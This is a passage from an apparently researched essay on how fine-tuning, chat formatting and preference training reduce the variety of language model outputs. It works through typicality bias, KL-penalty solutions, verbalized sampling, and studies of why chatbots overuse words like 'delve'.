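The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing. The story prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of ideas such as the moon being a giant egg that has started to hatch. GPT-4.1 mini compared the resulting stories with the base model's.

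| Version | Effectively distinct stories | Average distance | Lexical diversity | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | 0.54 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, fine-tuned only | 2.9 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned only | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 6.7–7.0 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

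Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change in every column. A person who asks for one story will probably get a better one from the finished model. The drawback is that many people using the same prompt will get similar stories. The win rates may overstate the improvement, because automatic judges tend to favour chatbot prose, and Instruct's training data included answers from GPT-4.1 itself.

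The tuned models' outputs became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. For example, two invented openings, "The keeper lit the lamp for the last time" and "One final evening, Marta trimmed her wick above a darkening sea," share almost no words but describe the same event. Sixteen such openings would have high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity. The stories can still differ in their details, such as whether the keeper drowns or retires, and the logical measure stayed above 1 for both finished models.

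The base model's lexical diversity score is probably also low because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, which reduces the number of different phrases. At the model's recommended settings, its score on this task was 0.36 instead of 0.23. Part of the rise after fine-tuning may therefore reflect less repetition within each story rather than a richer vocabulary.

None of these measures captures the default voice directly. Sixteen stories with unrelated plots could score as diverse even if they all had the same dreamy tone. The measures also compare only answers to the same prompt, so they wouldn't detect that a phrase appears in answers to every prompt.

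### Sentence patterns inherited from a teacher

Distillation passes on style as well as subject matter. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) identify a model's teacher from the model's sentence patterns. Like Shaib and colleagues, they count part-of-speech sequences, in this case three to five words long, and average the counts over each possible teacher's answers. They then drop the 15% of patterns that vary least between teachers and look for the teacher whose remaining counts are unusually close to the student's.

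They tried this on 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two small Qwen models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Ten of the 12 had received no more R1 text in that further training. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12 models, with both mathematics and conversation prompts. It didn't pick R1 for the two Qwen models before they were trained on R1's outputs, so the match probably doesn't come from a resemblance that was already there.

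Jang and colleagues also used mathematics prompts to follow 13 public training histories. In each one, the teacher's patterns appeared with supervised fine-tuning and were still detectable after every later stage, so preference training and reinforcement learning don't necessarily replace a copied style. More supervised fine-tuning sometimes replaces it, and in other tests it made the earlier teacher impossible to identify. The method can't reliably distinguish closely related teachers.

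These results concern patterns of three to five words, which are much smaller than the plan of an essay. They are still more direct evidence of a shared style than Olmo's diversity scores, and they point to a specific way chatbots from different developers could end up writing similar sentences.

### What the chat format adds

The markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's also make the output less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without these markers. Across nine tasks, diversity was higher without the markers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on WritingPrompts, the average embedding distance was 0.42 without the markers and 0.33 with them. (The Olmo study used different embeddings, so the distances aren't comparable.) The effect doesn't depend on preference training, since it also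 appeared in a version of Tülu 3 that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

The mixture of document types described earlier may explain this. If the markers appeared in a model's training data only before example answers, they are near-certain evidence that another such answer comes next. Olmo 3 closely fits this case. Ettinger and colleagues kept the markers out of its midtraining data because, in trials, the base model started producing them in its own output. The markers therefore first appeared in Olmo's training during supervised fine-tuning.

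Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced diversity in Yun and colleagues' tests, though less than the full format did. With the full format, the model's next-token probabilities were also more concentrated from early in the answer, and raising the temperature increased diversity less than it did without the format. Telling a small Llama model to be creative raised the average distance between its stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the format raised it to 0.48.

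A model trained with markers may fail to treat text as a request when they are removed. In a test on 805 general questions, a reward model gave higher scores to answers produced with the format. To separate this problem from the format's effect on variety, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same examples without markers. On eight of nine tasks, its answers were more diverse than those of the model trained and prompted with markers, and the reward model also scored its answers higher. A model can therefore learn to answer well without markers and keep more of its variety. But the gains in diversity were small on two of the three story tasks, so the format explains only part of the narrowing.

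### Choosing a subject before writing

Springer and colleagues propose a way to keep a base model's range through supervised fine-tuning. They separate the choice of content from the writing of the answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ a possible choice of content and $y$ the answer, their target is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q^{\star}(y\mid x,z).$$

The choice of content, $R$, should stay as it was in pretraining, while the way of answering, $Q^{\star}$, should come from the fine-tuning examples.

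Another model first adds short tags to the pretraining text, giving details such as topic, place and the names of characters. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. In fine-tuning, the example answers also have tags, but the training loss ignores nearly all of them, so the model learns to write answers that fit the tags without learning which tags the examples favour. When given a prompt, it generates tags and then an answer that fits them.

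The researchers measured the variety of stories by the entropy of eight features, such as genre and location. In the model with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning reduced this entropy from 8.56 to 6.88, while fine-tuning with tags reduced it only to 8.30. Fine-tuning with tags therefore avoided about 85% of the loss in this model, the largest of three, compared with 73% in the smallest and 56% in the middle one. With tags, average scores on standard benchmarks were within about 1.5 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

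Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left the tags out of pretraining, so developers can't simply add the method to an existing base model. The researchers tested models only up to 2.5 billion parameters and didn't include preference training, which could narrow the choice of tags again.

The method deliberately leaves the manner of writing to the fine-tuning examples, and one of the published fairy tales suggests that the default voice can remain even when the tags are unusual. The tags specify Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, but the story opens in "a quiet corner of the world where time seemed to bend".

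## How raters' liking for familiar text narrows a model's output

In Olmo 3 Instruct, preference training removed variety that the model still had after supervised fine-tuning. The raters' preferences may be one cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favour the more familiar of the answers they compare, and that preference training turns this slight tendency into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer.

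### Typicality bias

Typicality bias is a preference for familiar, predictable text when quality is equal. *Verbalized Sampling* bases the idea on research in psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things they have met often. Research on processing fluency finds that text that is easy to take in seems truer and better. Schema congruity theory predicts that people accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already expect.

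Suppose a rater compares two accurate explanations of why leaves change colour. One gives the usual account in the usual order, while the other starts with the colour of a banana. The rater understands the usual account faster and marks it as slightly more helpful. Ease of reading can be a real merit, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher rating is due to bias towards familiar text.

Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to an answer, since such a model learns how often people write things. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, the reward is

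$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The first term is the answer's true quality, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (The paper adds a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect on which answer wins.) The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, then gives the chance that a rater chooses answer $a$ over answer $b$:

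$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is twice as probable under the reference model. With $\alpha=0.1$, the more probable answer gets an extra 0.07 of reward, and raters prefer it in 51.7% of comparisons. This bias would be too small to notice in a single rater's work.

### Why preference training enlarges the bias

Preference training with reinforcement learning usually looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

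$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence again, this time between two models' probabilities for whole answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

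The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-reward answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Leaving out the prompt to save space, both terms are averages over the model's answers, so they combine into

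$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a distribution called $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also gives. Training can't change $Z$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

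The last step is to put in the biased reward. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power can change their relative proportions. The power is 1 when there is no bias, which leaves the proportions as they were. Any positive bias raises it above 1, making common answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

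The formula uses the same model to define familiarity and to start training. In practice, preference training usually starts from a fine-tuned model, and the penalty measures the distance from that model. If raters' sense of what is familiar follows the base model, the reference term becomes $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Common answers still gain probability, on top of any changes fine-tuning has already made.

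### Three equally good answers

In the earlier example, a short prompt led to an opinion column 50% of the time, a forum reply 30% and a personal story 20%. Suppose these are now three equally good answers. If $\alpha=\beta$, the power is 2. The squares of the probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and dividing each square by 0.38 gives the second row of the table. The third row uses a power of 7.

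| Strength of the bias | Column | Forum reply | Personal story | Chance that two answers match | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% | 1 |
| $\alpha=\beta$ | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.5 |
| $\alpha=6\beta$ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 94% | 0.14 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the second row requires $\alpha=0.1$, which means raters choose the column over the personal story only 52% of the time. The third row requires $\alpha=0.6$, which means they choose it 63% of the time. Training on that 63% preference produces a model that gives the column about 600 times as often as the personal story.

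The penalty does little to protect the rarer answers. A model that always wrote a column would have a divergence of 0.69 from the original, which lowers its reward by only 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A rare answer can still survive if it is clearly better. In the third row, the personal story would end up as common as the column only if unbiased raters chose it about 66% of the time. Without the familiarity bias in the reward, 52% would be enough.

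*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under such a penalty every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee holds even in the third row, where the personal story has a probability of 0.002. It rules out total collapse, but it still allows a collapse so close to total that no user could tell the difference.

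### How this differs from a low temperature

Temperature also raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, and the last column of the table gives the temperature with the same effect, $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. But preference training changes the model itself, and the formula applies to whole answers, whereas temperature acts on single tokens.

A low temperature and a bias towards typical answers can favour different openings. Suppose a model begins an essay with "Cities" 60% of the time and "When" 40% of the time. After "Cities" it writes one of six equally likely essays, and after "When" it always writes the same one. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Cities" to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the seven whole essays and rescaling them instead gives the "When" essay 73%, because each of the others started at only 10%. A bias towards typical answers favours text that is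 predictable from beginning to end, so it may favour fixed plans more than a low temperature would.

Raising the temperature afterwards doesn't cleanly undo this narrowing. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that they concentrated probability on a few valid continuations, with a long tail that mixed valid and invalid tokens. A higher temperature moved probability away from the top continuations, but much of it went to invalid tokens. In the same study, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

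### Estimating the bias from ratings

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also tended to score higher for helpfulness.

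Raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer more typical than its rival by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

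The main estimates can't go straight into the formula, because the units differ. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the researchers used the average per token so that long answers wouldn't look untypical just for being long. For answers of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token is only about 0.003 for the whole answer. With $\beta=0.1$, this conversion lowers the power from 6.7 to 1.03, so the estimates no longer correspond to the extreme third row of the table.

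The bias could still matter. In the Llama estimate, a difference of one standard deviation in typicality corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 in reward. According to the solution above, a reward gap multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so a gap of 0.35 multiplies them by about 33 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The ratings are therefore consistent with a strong effect, but the power of 7 applies literally only to very short answers, such as a name or a number.

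More seriously, $\alpha$ may not measure bias alone. Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in clarity, relevance or completeness, and a base model may give higher probabilities to text that is better in those ways. If so, raters with no preference for familiar text would still produce a positive $\alpha$.

The same doubt applies more strongly to another of the paper's tests, because it didn't match the answers for correctness. Five base models scored 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases. Agreement was lowest on summaries that people had compared, at 51.6% to 56.4%. It was 57.5% to 60.2% on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's judgements rather than people's, so replacing human raters with a model would probably not remove the tendency, whatever its cause. The automatic evaluators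 in the essay comparison also favoured common arguments, which supports the same conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a central cause of mode collapse, based on these correlations and the derivation. They did not train one model on biased ratings and another on corrected ones, a comparison that would show how much of the lost variety the bias accounts for.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

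The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. In the paper's main illustration, a user asks a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee and gets the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because "it got mugged". If the user instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the chatbot gives five different ones.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but that the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a varied set. Picking at random from a plain list gives every item an equal chance, whereas asking the model to write a probability for each item could reproduce the base model's proportions. Their proof shows that this can work if the probabilities are accurate, but whether they are has to be tested.

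The method was tested on poems, stories and jokes, with five answers per request and 30 answers per topic. The diversity score is the average embedding distance, expressed as a percentage and averaged over the models. In a separate test, people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
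| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting does. The improvement over the plain list is only 6% to 20%. The list alone accounts for 59% of the gain in diversity score for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human ratings favour the probabilities more, since people found the listed stories hardly more varied than stories written one at a time, but that test used only one model per task and 30 pairs per method.

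The results also vary between models. GPT-4.1's poems scored 10.6 with or without a plain list, and 15.2 when the list included probabilities. For o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the plain list was slightly more varied. With the standard version of the method, quality fell by one to three points out of 100, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A test on the names of American states gives the clearest evidence that the written probabilities carry information. The researchers counted how often each state appears in a large collection of web text and measured how far the models' answers diverged from those proportions. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence was 0.54 for single answers, 0.44 for a plain list of all 50 states and 0.14 for states with probabilities, so the method roughly recovered the frequencies in web text. This is an easy case, because a model may have learned which states people mention most,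 and all the possible answers can be listed, which is impossible for essays.

The researchers also followed the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through its training. With direct prompts, its diversity score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, the score after preference training was about 15%, roughly two-thirds of the base level. Much of the variety was therefore still available under a different prompt. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of the original pretrained layers in tuned models and found that their answers became more varied, even when the prompt already asked for probabilities.

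### Lists without probabilities

In the wording that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses for a comparison, the prompt asks for several responses and a probability for each, and adds the instruction "Randomly sample the responses from the full distribution." Any of these three changes could be responsible for the gain.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers. It adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and expresses the total as a percentage of the highest possible. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, this percentage is the share of valid answers that the model names. The table gives the results after 50 answers.

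| Questions | Model | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Fixed set of answers | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Open-ended | Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Open-ended | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% |

The plain list did better in three of the four comparisons. Liu and colleagues also tried giving both requests as standing instructions, separate from the user's question. In that setup, after 50 answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's score on the fixed sets from 72.0% to 79.2% and made almost no difference in the other three comparisons. Neither standing instruction beat asking for a plain list in the user's question. These results suggest that asking for probabilities adds little for many requests. They don't directly contradict the results on poems and stories, because the tasks, models and measure were different.

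*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this with a simpler test. It gave GPT-4o a target distribution, such as a fair coin or a random whole number from 1 to 5, and asked for lists of different lengths. The error is the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. For the numbers from 1 to 5, it was 0.60 with one answer per request, 0.24 with two and 0.00 with five. For the coin, it fell from 0.45 with one answer to 0.00 with two. Averaging out random noise would reduce the error gradually, so the sudden drop suggests that the model uses the answers already in its list to fill in the missing options.

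Liu and colleagues found that quality declined and became less consistent further down a long list. For a randomly chosen model, the average answer to one set of open questions was 49.3 units long when written alone and 17.1 when written as part of a list. A user who wants one good story is probably better off asking for just one than for a list.

The success of lists doesn't show what caused the narrowing either. A model that lost variety because it was trained on a narrow set of example answers would also write different jokes if asked for five at once. Verbalized sampling shows that narrowed models retain other answers, which fits typicality bias and every rival explanation.

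### Narrowing without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective can produce a narrow model even if no rater is biased. They start from the same solution, $\pi^*$, and compare two answers. The total $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

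When $\beta$ is 0.1 and two equally likely answers differ in reward by 0.3, training makes the higher-reward answer $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as the other. That gap may reflect a real difference in quality, a quirk of the reward model or the mood of a few raters. GX-Chen and colleagues note that developers commonly use a $\beta$ of 0.001, at which a gap of only 0.1 makes one answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A model trained to the exact solution would then give a single answer to almost any prompt.

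Typicality bias is a special case of this formula, in which the reward gap comes from familiarity. Without that bias, the favourite need not be a common answer. In the example with three answers, suppose the personal story earns 0.3 more reward than the column. Its odds relative to the column rise from 0.4 to about 8, so the model narrows towards a form it used to write less often than the column.

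If the rewards are exactly equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the answers keep their original odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. A 50:30:20 split stays 50:30:20, so training has not reduced the base model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure, because by their definition a diverse model gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Equal rewards explain why training fails to add variety among good answers, but any loss of variety must have another cause.

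They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, and a fixed rule, with no human raters, gave full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting odds were extreme, the exact solution doesn't predict this, so training itself must have caused some of the narrowing.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one mechanism. The ideal model would remove every wrong answer and keep the right ones in their original proportions, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. With a small $\beta$, training then moves towards distributions that the network can represent and that contain almost no wrong answers. The easiest of these contain only a few different right answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement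 Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully.

The effect was much smaller in a test closer to ordinary chatbot training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. Two standard algorithms reduced the semantic diversity of the answers from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of clearly distinct answers hardly changed, falling from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, and the number of different phrases rose. A normal training run stops long before it reaches the objective's exact solution, so an objective that permits extreme narrowing doesn't necessarily cause it in practice.

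Their proposed correction gives extra reward to good answers that have low probability under the reference model. For answers above a quality threshold, the bonus grows by $\beta$ for each unit drop in log-probability. In the first formula, this is a typicality bias with $\alpha=-\beta$, so the power becomes zero and all good answers should end up equally likely. In the "1 or 2" task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. On the user requests, the better version of the correction raised the number of distinct answers to 4.62 but left semantic diversity at 0.193.

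### Telling the two accounts apart

Under both accounts, a weaker penalty should produce a narrower model, so changing $\beta$ alone would not distinguish them. A better experiment would train two copies of a model with the same prompts, $\beta$ and human ratings. For one copy, the researchers would first estimate the part of the reward that depends on familiarity and subtract it. If typicality bias is the main cause, that copy should keep most of its variety among equally good answers. If the objective is the main cause, it should narrow nearly as much as the other copy, because other differences in reward would remain.

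The direction of the narrowing could also help identify its cause. If typicality bias is responsible, the answers that gain should be those the base model already gave high probability, even on prompts where careful judges see no difference in quality. Arbitrary errors in a reward model would favour familiar and unfamiliar answers about equally often. Testing this would require a reward model and long training runs that, unlike most of the "1 or 2" runs, don't drift towards common answers on their own. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor GX-Chen and colleagues ran such a test, and both causes could well operate at once.

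Neither account explains variety lost before preference training begins. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for almost all of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think, although its objective has no raters, reward or KL penalty. Both formulas start from the fine-tuned model, so if fine-tuning has already made the column 90% of the answers, unbiased raters who rewarded every answer equally would still leave it at 90%.

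## Why chatbots overused the word "delve"

Typicality bias favours wording that people already use often, so it can't easily explain why chatbots took up a word that people rarely wrote. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that "delves" appeared about once in every five million words of biomedical abstracts from 2020. By early 2024 the rate was nearly 70 times as high, and people on social media were pointing to the word as a sign of ChatGPT. The main suspected causes are the ratings people give chatbots' answers and the reward models that learn from those ratings.

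### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from the study of epidemics. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, and they calculated the equivalent for words. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, $p$ is the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. The prediction for 2024 extends the trend from 2021 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

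$$q_{2024}=p_{2022}+2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0).$$

If a word was already in decline, the formula assumes that it would have held steady, which keeps the estimate of excess use cautious.

The ratio of a word's observed frequency to its predicted frequency, $p/q$, highlights rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common in 2024 as predicted. "Underscores" was 13.8 times as common and "showcasing" 10.7 times. Common words stand out more when the predicted frequency is subtracted from the observed one, $p-q$. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

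Vocabulary also changes when research topics do. In 2021, 190 words passed the researchers' threshold for excess use, and nearly all of them were about the subject matter, such as "pandemic". In 2024, 454 words passed it, and 379 of these were style words, mostly verbs. A new topic, such as a disease, can't explain why authors in so many fields began to use words like "underscore" more often.

Kobak and colleagues estimated how many abstracts had gone through a language model by counting those with at least one marker word. They did this separately for two groups of markers, one of 291 rarer words and one of ten common words, including "comprehensive" and "notably". The shares of 2024 abstracts containing a marker were 13.6 and 13.4 percentage points higher than predicted, so they estimated that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

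The estimate is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding a marker. Suppose that models processed a share $\pi$ of the abstracts, that a share $a$ of these contain a marker, and that a share $b$ would have contained one anyway. The gap is then

$$\Delta=\pi(a-b).$$

For example, if $\pi$ is 30%, $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 15%, the gap is 13.5%, less than half the true share of 30%. Kobak and colleagues suspect that actual use was above 30%, because the gap exceeded 30% in some groups of papers, such as computational papers from China (41%).

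The minimum assumes that only models caused the excess. If people pick up "delve" from their reading and start using it themselves, some of the excess comes from abstracts written without a model. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (a 2026 study) cites research showing that such words also rose abruptly in spontaneous speech in podcasts and academic talks. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of using the models directly. They also warn that the gaps of about 5% for Britain and 20% for South Korea may not reflect differences in use alone, since native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting the words.

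### What the models wrote

Published papers show only the model wording that authors kept, so Juzek and Ward measured model output directly. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one words were more common in the new abstracts than in the originals and had also risen sharply in PubMed for no obvious reason. A rise in PubMed alone would not have been enough to identify the words ChatGPT overuses. "Mash", for example, rose tenfold, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it.

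The table gives rates per million words for five of the 21. The PubMed figures are averages over all years.

| Word | PubMed abstracts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| showcases | 1.1 | 29 | 4 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| emphasizing | 9.9 | 138 | 368 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |

GPT-3.5 used "delves" more than 500 times as often as the PubMed authors did. The newer GPT-4o-mini used it much less, but used "underscores" 17 times as often as GPT-3.5. Both models worked from the same summaries, but only GPT-4o-mini was told to act as "a world-leading scientist", which may account for some of the difference.

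### Training data, architecture and raters

Juzek and Ward first considered whether the models were repeating their training text. They looked for the 21 words in PubMed, scientific preprints, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news text. "Delves" was most common in the preprints, at 3.2 per million, far below the rate in GPT-3.5's abstracts. This makes the training text an unlikely cause but doesn't exclude it, because OpenAI hasn't published that text. The word could also be common in one kind of document but rare across a whole collection, and a request for an abstract might lead the model to imitate that kind.

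Juzek and Ward then gave human and GPT-3.5 abstracts to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share an architecture. The base model's average entropy was almost the same for both sets, at 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for GPT-3.5's. The chat model's was 1.05 for the human abstracts and 0.89 for GPT-3.5's. Because only the chat model showed a clear difference, they conclude that architecture is probably not the main cause of the overuse and that fine-tuning or human feedback may be.

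Juzek and Ward interpret lower entropy as less surprise at the text. Strictly, entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next word, regardless of which word follows. GPT-3.5's abstracts also differ from human ones in more than 21 words, and the chat version of Llama 2 had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The result is therefore consistent with raters having an effect, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Juzek and Ward also list sampling settings such as temperature among the possible causes, but didn't test them.

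In their last test, they showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none, and asked them to choose between the two. If raters had taught the models these words, participants should have favoured the abstracts that contained them. Overall, they slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, by a margin that chance could explain. When "delve" was in the first sentence, about 58% chose the version without the words. In the remaining pairs, just under 52% chose the version with them, which is too close to an even split to mean much.

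Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots and marked it down. They also think forcing words into an abstract made the writing worse. For instance, "surpasses" reads oddly in an abstract that has nothing to do with outperforming a rival.

### A larger imitation of the feedback procedure

Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to fix these problems in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. This time they took the words from a model's behaviour, by having the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often.

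The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored each version by how many of the tuned model's overused words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of about the same length. Because they had not forced any words in, the differences were more like those that raters see in practice.

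The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. All came from Global South countries where English is an official or widely used language. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast to have read the texts, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the words that the tuned model overuses 52.4% of the time.

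The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gives the same 52.4% with an implied standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The difference from 50% is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

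If the preference is real, it could matter even though it is small. Under the formula for preference training in the previous section, a rate of 52.4% makes the favoured version about 2.6 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 15,000 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.01.

The study provides little evidence about "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of the original 21 words. Raters were also less likely to choose the high-scoring version when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama. Only 46.6% chose it in those pairs, compared with 54.5% in the others. They may again have been reacting against a known chatbot word, but the researchers noticed the split only after seeing the results. As with Llama 2, the tuned model had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so its vocabulary could have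 come from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

### Did raters pass on their own English?

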